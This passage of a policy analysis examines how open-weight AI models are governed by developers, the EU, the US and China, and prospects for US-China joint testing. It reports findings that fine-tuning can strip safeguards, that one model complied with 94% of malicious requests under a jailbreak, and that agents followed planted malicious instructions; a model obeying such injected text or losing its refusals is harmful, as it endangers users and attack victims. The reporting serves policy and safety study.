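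In every case, the company that wanted to publish the model also made the final decision. DeepSeek separates evaluators from release managers, so an employee who finds a problem doesn't have to please the person waiting to launch the model. But they all work for the same firm, and the committee that approves releases includes the product and operations teams. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The doubt is reasonable, because open-weight developers win users mainly by publishing better models than their rivals have, and DeepSeek's policy would place those models in L2 or L3.

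Outside testing is more common than it was in 2025. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were published, and Z.ai gave its security partners early access. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an assessment that DeepSeek could not change. None of these testers could have stopped a release. Concordia AI published its findings on V4 Pro in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model.

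The pool of outside experts is also small. Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek adopted, wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, and was then paid to test DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its report was unflattering enough to suggest that it kept its independence. But Concordia AI designs the standard, advises one developer and tests that developer's competitor, so it has several relationships to protect and would face questions about conflicts of interest if it were an accounting firm.

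Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests once the weights are public, though too late to stop that release. If DeepSeek states in a model card that a model can't help with cyberattacks, researchers may refute the claim within days, which gives a company that cares about its reputation a reason to report honestly. Researchers can't check a safety margin that DeepSeek keeps in its internal records, because testing the model doesn't reveal the company's reasoning.

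The best evidence that a policy restrains a company would be a finished model that the company hosts but whose weights it declines to publish for a stated safety reason, even though a rival would benefit. None of the releases in the table is such a case. Safety concerns led Z.ai to delay publishing its weights and Moonshot to weaken its model first, but both companies eventually published. DeepSeek's L3 tier is the first published rule from a leading open-weight developer in China that could produce such a case.

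Chinese companies may soon be unable to decide on their own whether to publish weights. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe an emerging approach in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, but frontier capabilities would first have to pass a security review.

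## What do the European Union, the United States and China require?

Among the European Union, the United States and China, only the European Union has a general law that imposes safety duties on anyone who publishes the weights of a very powerful model. US federal law imposes no such duties. China's binding rules cover AI services that companies offer to the public in China, and the tiered system that Cheung and Wang describe is not yet law. All three also issue voluntary guidance.

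### The European Union: an exemption that stops at the frontier

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places AI on the European market, wherever they are based, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. A free release can count. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. Moonshot therefore has the same duties as Mistral when it puts weights on Hugging Face.

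Under the Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Articles 53 and 54 exempt free and open-source models from the requirements for documentation, information for other companies and a representative, but still require the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data, so a typical open-weight model under the MIT licence qualifies. According to the Commission's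 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or if the developer charges for it.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. By a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. By that rule, the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²², less than 1/400 of the threshold. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ and lose the exemption.

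Computing power is easy to count but an imperfect sign of danger. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's published figures. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Unless R1's extra training tripled that number, R1 was below the threshold when its release alarmed governments in January 2025.

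A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but does not need permission to publish the model. It must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Publishing the weights weakens some of these duties. Protecting them against theft becomes pointless, and the developer will hear of fewer incidents to report. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would work only for a hosted service.

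### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it fulfils its legal duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release. It therefore encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. Mistral signed, Meta publicly refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025.

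The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as clever prompts, and they must consider how they plan to release the model. Read strictly, these commitments rule out publishing a dangerous model that is protected mainly by its refusals. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as companies did under the Seoul commitments, although a European regulator can now ask to see the company's reasoning and fine it if it has neglected its legal duties.

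The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the German law firm Heuking (2026), the regulation left the provisions on general-purpose models unchanged. It expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also delayed the deadlines for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. These delays affect many companies that build products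 on open models, but they don't change the duties of the developers who publish the weights.

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the new date by which providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video had to start marking the output as artificial, as the Act's transparency rules require. These rules also apply to open-source systems.

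### When does a modifier become the provider?

Most people who download a powerful model change it. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with duties of their own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

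The Commission's limit protects a law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts and could not document how somebody else trained it, but it also protects people who remove safeguards. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly 0.05% as much training as the original model, about 1/600 of the limit. Removing a model's refusals takes even less training. A modification can therefore make a model much more dangerous without making anyone responsible for the new version under the rules for general-purpose models.

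The Commission could add a test based on what the modification does. For example, it could treat anyone who publishes a model whose safeguards were deliberately removed as the model's provider. Regulators would then have to determine whether a safeguard was removed deliberately or weakened by accident. Counting the calculations used in a modification avoids that dispute but doesn't measure the effect on safety. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

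### The United States: encouragement without duties

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. It leaves the decision to publish to the developer. The plan calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it does not make publication depend on the result. Testing under the executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary. American developers have no general federal duty to test model weights, report on them or reduce their risks, either before or after publishing them.

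California is an exception in the United States. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, whether their models are open or closed. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and the strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

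Bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in December 2026. For open weights, the most important feature of any such bill is when it lets the government act. If American companies needed approval before release, the government could stop them from publishing a dangerous model while the weights were still private. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would add little once people had copied it. Neither power would stop a developer in Beijing from publishing, so to keep dangerous models from circulating, Congress would also need an import ban or an agreement with China.

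A licensing law could also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects publication, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Those protections would probably be short deadlines, published criteria and quick judicial review.

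### Should America ban Chinese models?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By the end of that month, according to Cheung and Wang, the discussion in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that state where a model comes from. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reported in August that the Trump administration had floated a ban and that American technology companies were protesting. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Later that month, some safety experts still predicted a ban.

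Two worries drove the debate. One is that attackers will misuse Chinese models, and the other is that honest American users will be harmed or become dependent on a rival. Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, places the second worry in a wider contest over which country shapes the technology. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

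A ban would do much more about the second worry. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, considers what a ban would look like and whether anyone could enforce it. That depends on whom it targets. The government can easily stop its own agencies and contractors from using a model, and it can inspect the large companies that host models for others, but it cannot find every copy on a private disk. Criminals would keep their copies, while law-abiding businesses would lose cheap tools they use heavily. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

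Opponents of a ban want the United States to compete instead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, and pay only when they deliver open models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. Hedlin also wants federal agencies to favour secure American open-weight models for some of their work, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. An American proposal for common safety rules, Hedlin adds, would look less like an attempt to cripple Chinese industry if American companies also had open models that the rules would restrict.

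That diplomatic point is persuasive, but the safety argument depends on research that has not yet succeeded. A capable, freely available American model helps attackers as much as a Chinese one does, unless its safeguards survive tampering. No current method ensures that a frontier model's safeguards will do so. Hedlin's payments could help if the safety criteria required models to pass a tampering test.

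Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a different bargain in the Manhattan Institute brief. The leading laboratories want protection from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, each laboratory that uses this protection would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks. This would give outsiders a say before publication, which no current American rule does. The schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models on time, so the law would need to specify what happens when a model fails.

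### Which export controls still work?

Export controls are the strongest power the United States has used on AI so far. They require a company to get a licence before it sends a sensitive item abroad or shares it with a foreigner. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on AI models and chips, described in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights because American export law generally does not control information that anyone can obtain.

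The rule never had much effect. Cheung and Wang report that the government rescinded it two days before companies had to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the relevant licence category as still existing but unenforced. These accounts differ on the legal status, but under either one the government enforces no control on published weights.

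On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every customer's nationality in real time. According to Lawfare, the licence requirement was the first American export control on an AI model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising access without borders.

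The order's legal basis remains uncertain. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers and only answers crossed the border, and the Harvard Law Review questions whether a company exports anything by answering a foreigner's prompt. The order took effect immediately because Anthropic could cut off access to the model. The Commerce Department later eased it. A similar letter to Z.ai about GLM-5.2 would not have worked, even if American law had applied to the company, because nobody could disable the copies already downloaded.

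Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The candidates differ a good deal:

| What the government restricts | Effect on a model that is already public |
|---|---|
| Sending the weights abroad | None, because anyone can download them |
| Foreigners' use of the developer's hosted version | Very small, because other companies and private users run their own copies |
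| Sale of chips for running models | Partial: limits large-scale use of the biggest models, but not use of small ones |
| Sale of chips for training | None on this model, but it may slow the next one |

Controls on chips are useful mainly because the best open models are large. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A gang without this hardware would have to rent it, and governments can require cloud companies to check their customers. The barrier is lower for an attacker who needs only one slow copy, and it disappears as small models improve.

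Chip controls clearly hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which he said put it two years behind. Yet Chinese companies have kept publishing better models, which an August article in Just Security treats as evidence against a strategy built on denial. Cheung and Wang make the stronger point that developers who lack chips have an extra reason to publish weights, because others can then improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Webster adds that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. The controls may therefore have made Chinese AI more open.

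An earlier article in Just Security concluded that export controls on open models would be easy to evade, and recommended choosing how to release each model according to its risk. This is sound advice for a developer's own government, but it gives the US government no power over releases in China.

### China: law for services, guidance for models

China's main binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They apply to services built on open and closed models alike, as Özcan and colleagues explain, and deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing models for unexpected dangerous abilities. The Measures exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer that runs a chatbot for Chinese users has to comply, but the Measures do not require separate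 approval for uploading the same model's weights to Hugging Face.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. It too covers services, and the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means that it is recommended. Regulators can still refer to such a standard when deciding whether a service is safe enough, so companies have good reason to follow it.

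The documents that deal most directly with open models are the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as closer to a "declaration" of goals and principles. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0, issued in September 2025, responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. Eight months earlier, DeepSeek-R1 had shown how quickly a Chinese model could spread.

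新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, a committee that works under the Chinese government, released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists unreliable safeguards as a weakness of both closed and open models, and its account of the problem is accurate. According to the framework, the developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, outsiders find them hard to audit and users cannot adjust them. With open models, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

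The committee also warns that AI lets people without technical skill carry out complex cyberattacks. It counts foreign export controls as a security risk too, because another country could cut off China's supply of chips, software and services. Open weights protect against that risk, since nobody can withdraw a model that a Chinese bank already has on its own machines. Chinese officials can therefore find security arguments in the framework both for and against an open release.

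Version 3.0 is guidance. In a television interview reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. The interviewer mentioned prohibited conduct and red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Such rules constrain users more than publishers, and Chinese authorities could apply them only to people within their reach.

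China's checks are also incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. A research official said in the same report that China had built an assessment system combining companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If Beijing applied those checks before a release, its procedure for open weights would be stricter than the EU's.

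### Will Beijing restrict releases?

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage openness, and he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Many foreign observers noticed only the call for openness. Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. A week before Kimi K3, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggested that limits might now be necessary.

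According to a July Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. In May, at a discussion convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would register ordinary open technology with a regulator, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed.

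Chen's tiers would mainly protect China. Officials might keep a harmless model closed because it revealed valuable Chinese techniques, but could allow the release of one that endangered foreign hospitals if they saw no threat to China. The scholar Huang Li's proposal comes closer to preventing misuse. It would forbid publishing weights that could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The clause on computer systems is very broad, since any good programming model can find some weaknesses. Applied literally, that clause would have blocked Kimi K3 and probably every leading Chinese model since.

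Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger for Beijing to act than the one people often suggest, dissidents using open models against the Communist Party, though the threat of such attacks had evidently not yet been enough. He doubts the dissident scenario because anyone who tries to reach many Chinese citizens online has to pass identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, since most people cannot run the largest models at scale and the United States already has better ones. Zhipu itself publishes weights, and the engineer's argument does not account for criminals, who can do damage without matching a state's capabilities.

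Companies could keep some models closed for commercial reasons, even if no law requires it. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the family. But the Chinese government gains a lot from openness. Foreign developers get used to Chinese technology, and the legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. According to the newsletter China Policy, the government is trying to bring the open-source ecosystem onshore and standardise it, which would give the government more control without ending the publication of models.

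Beijing may not need a new law to stop a release. As Webster points out, it can stop Chinese companies by legal or other means. Outsiders might see only that a company had kept a model closed, and not know whether the reason was safety, profit or an informal instruction from an official.

### One model in three jurisdictions

A hypothetical example shows how these rules fit together. A developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, offers it as a chatbot in China and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. A company in Denver fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10²² calculations to remove its refusals, so that security consultants can use it without constant refusals, and publishes its version. A Dutch company builds that version into a paid service that tests hospital networks for weaknesses.

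| Company | Under Chinese rules | Under American federal rules | Under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou developer | The Interim Measures cover the chatbot; the weights fall under guidance | No safety duty | No exemption: it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents and inform companies that build on it |
| Denver company | None | No safety duty | Not a model provider, because it used a thousandth of the original computing power |
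| Dutch company | None | None | Provider of an AI system: it must follow the transparency rules, and the high-risk rules later if its service falls under them |

The companies owe each other very little. The MIT licence requires the Denver company to keep the copyright notice and the licence text, in which the Hangzhou developer disclaims all liability. The Dutch company is entitled to information from the Hangzhou developer about the original model's abilities and limits. But the Dutch company uses the Denver version, which behaves differently, and nobody has to document that version. If the Hangzhou developer were DeepSeek, its own policy would require a separate approval for the weights, but a hospital in Europe could not enforce that policy.

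Suppose a criminal downloads the Denver version and uses it to shut down a hospital in Lyon. He could be prosecuted under French law if the police found him. The Dutch company did nothing wrong, because the attacker never used its service. The Hangzhou developer may have broken the AI Act if it failed to consider that someone would remove the refusals, but the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no property in Europe. The Denver company made the change that mattered most to the attacker, but no AI law in the three jurisdictions required it to test the result.

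Victims can still sue, but would find it difficult. The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover the Denver company if that was a group of volunteers. If the company was a business, a patient injured by the failure of the hospital's machines could claim that the model was defective. The company would answer that the model worked exactly as advertised. The hospital could not claim for its own lost income under the directive, which allows only individuals to claim. Ordinary negligence law might help, but a court would have to decide whether a company that publishes a model is liable when a stranger on another continent uses it to commit a crime.

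The Hangzhou developer can also face conflicting rules. The Commission may demand detailed technical documentation, but handing it over might become an offence in China if the country adopted the idea raised at the Commerce Ministry's meetings and defined leaks of AI technology broadly. If the United States banned models by country of origin, the Denver company could no longer lawfully work with a model that its Dutch customer could still use.

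The developer can avoid the European duties only by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for the European market then counts as the model's provider. The Dutch company would therefore have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model it did not train, without the documentation needed to do so.

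## Can rival countries test open-weight models together and agree on limits?

Model weights published in one country can easily be used in others, where that country's laws are harder to enforce. A limit on dangerous releases would hold only if at least the United States and China agreed to it, since most of the leading developers work there. The two governments trust each other very little. In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, who researches safeguards, argued in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the two countries because each can check the other's models itself.

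### Inspection without trust

The Beijing workshop of December 2024 had called for tests that even countries with strained relations could trust. Loke and Casper think open weights make such tests possible, because researchers anywhere can download the files and check whether a model meets a standard, so a government doesn't have to rely on a rival developer's account. They also argue that Washington's AI Action Plan and China's industrial strategy both depend on open models, and that a disaster involving one could provoke a public backlash in both countries. They write that officials should therefore be able to agree that open-weight AI "doesn't need a 'Chernobyl Moment'".

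The US and Chinese governments already study the same dangers separately. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank close to the government tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI tests Chinese models. Loke and Casper propose connecting this work through a technical working group that meets regularly and takes advice from leading developers. The group could later write shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps discuss red lines.

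Their technical premise is correct but incomplete, because inspection has limits. Testers can find out what a model does when they prompt or fine-tune it in a particular way, but they can't prove that nobody will ever find further capabilities. The weights don't reveal what data the model learned from, and every test may miss a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only after a secret phrase. A rival can therefore confirm much more easily that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

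Testing also takes hardware. Loke and Casper's claim that countries need no "specialized infrastructure" between them is true of small models, but Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight. Many institutes would have to rent machines to run it, and China is short of advanced chips.

Two honest laboratories can also get different results. In AISI and CAISI's joint test, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a Chinese laboratory that repeated the ten attempts would have about a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9¹⁰). Each government might then suspect the other of cheating. They would have to agree beforehand on the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools the model may use and how much their results may differ.

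Reciprocity is a harder problem than any of these. American testers can freely inspect Kimi and GLM, while Chinese testers can inspect gpt-oss, Gemma and Ergo but not the best American models, which are closed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. Loke and Casper hope the working group would eventually cover closed models too, but the advantage they describe does not apply to those models.

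### What the safety institutes have tested together

Governments have some experience of joint testing, though only among friends. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander call China's absence unfortunate. By the middle of 2025 members of the network had carried out three exercises:

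| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and ability in several languages | A trial run for common methods |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Resistance to harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
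| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Lessons about how to test agents, more than scores |

The February exercise is the most instructive for rival countries. Singapore led the exercise, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in languages that included Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to get past refusals. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades. The grading model's reliability varied between languages, so an American institute that grades Chinese answers automatically could report a difference in safety that is really a difference in grading. A Chinese institute could make the same mistake with English.

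The institutes chose downloadable models for the first two exercises so that every participant could run the same model, which fits Loke and Casper's point about convenience. But friendly governments were testing ordinary models from friendly countries, so nobody had a motive to dispute the results. The exercises also did not measure what the models could do after harmful fine-tuning, the most important test for open weights. The United States took part in the first exercise but is missing from the lists of participants in the other two.

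In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the work accurately, since the network compares methods and has no power over developers. It may also make membership easier to defend in Washington.

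China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had not joined by then. It is a coalition of universities, laboratories and state-backed research institutes, with no single testing staff like AISI's. A foreign institute that wants to compare results must therefore find out which member did the testing and whether that member can speak for the government. This need not delay testing of open-weight models, because the network could publish a test and its settings, and any Chinese laboratory could run it without joining.

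### American tests of Chinese models

Meanwhile, CAISI has tested Chinese models without China's involvement. In autumn 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

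CAISI went on to evaluate later Chinese models. In November 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and also scored it for censorship. In April 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in the first part of that year was four months. The two figures are compatible because Epoch used a different index and looked at more than one model, but a negotiator could cite CAISI's figure to argue that Chinese models were far behind, or Epoch's to argue that they were close.

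CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also found the model potentially harder to hijack and trick than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI included ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model has to build a working attack from a known flaw. Kimi K3 could not solve the hardest levels. In the simulated network attack, the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, according to TechInformed.

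Governments can also use safety tests to fight a trade war, and CAISI is easy to accuse of doing so. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and administers export controls. Two of the four measures in its first DeepSeek evaluation were cost and adoption, which are unrelated to safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Loke and Casper warn that both sides may be tempted "to weaponize safety standards".

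The figures may still be sound. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses, which would be unlikely if its aim were propaganda, and British testers shared the work on Kimi K3. Anyone can check the 94% figure by downloading R1-0528 and testing it. The comparison's relevance is more doubtful. It can help a company choose the model that is safer to use unmodified, but it is of little use for judging the risk of deliberate misuse, since users can remove the refusals from American and Chinese open models alike.

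A Chinese laboratory can repeat CAISI's test exactly only if it has the questions. But publishing them would let developers train the next model on them, which would spoil the test for that model. The institutes could avoid this by exchanging questions privately after both have finished testing, or by each contributing half of a secret set. Either way, they would have to trust each other with the questions, but that requires less trust than accepting each other's conclusions.

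### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met specifically about AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks to trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made the promise conditional on the other's.

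American media reported that three AI topics were on the agenda for Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Loke and Casper note that neither government had confirmed this agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the visit that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

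Bessent's aim is reasonable for closed models, where it means guarding the weights against theft, but it makes no sense for open models unless someone stops their release. Nothing in the public record indicates that he asked China to stop releases, and MacCarthy and Schonander advised against asking. They wanted the talks to treat cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems as technical problems, and to include better safeguards for open models. They would exclude export controls and open-source policy, because Beijing would see pressure on its open models as a way to hold back its industry.

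Others wanted more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would constrain Chinese development and modestly limit American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and use by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals went too far for governments that had barely begun to talk. They preferred what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country describes its own precautions without making them depend on the other's.

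Parallel action works well for precautions that each country would want anyway, such as teaching its laboratories to filter virology data properly, and both countries gain from it. It works badly for withholding weights, because a company that withholds them needs some assurance that its competitors will too. The Brookings plan could improve the safeguards on open models, but it doesn't cover the decision to publish, which a limit on releases has to address.

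### What did Washington and Beijing agree in September?

The first AI dialogue under the new arrangement took place in September 2026, the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). That put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, which the Brookings authors had hoped to avoid.

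Accounts of the summit conflict, partly because they come from different days. On the morning of 24 September, before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China shared this position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). According to the read-out from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed to continue the dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The ministry also quoted Trump as saying that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had not yet published its own account.

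The agreement appeared only after the talks, in statements that both governments had issued by 26 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American fact sheet, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets it beside the text from China's State Council:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
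| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Open weights | No mention | No mention |

The two texts match on substance, and both governments agreed to a dialogue and a channel for incidents, so reports that the summit produced nothing new on AI are wrong. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so it does not limit the talks to systems more capable than people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Beijing kept writing "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, without contradiction, both the new channel and the absence of any major breakthrough.

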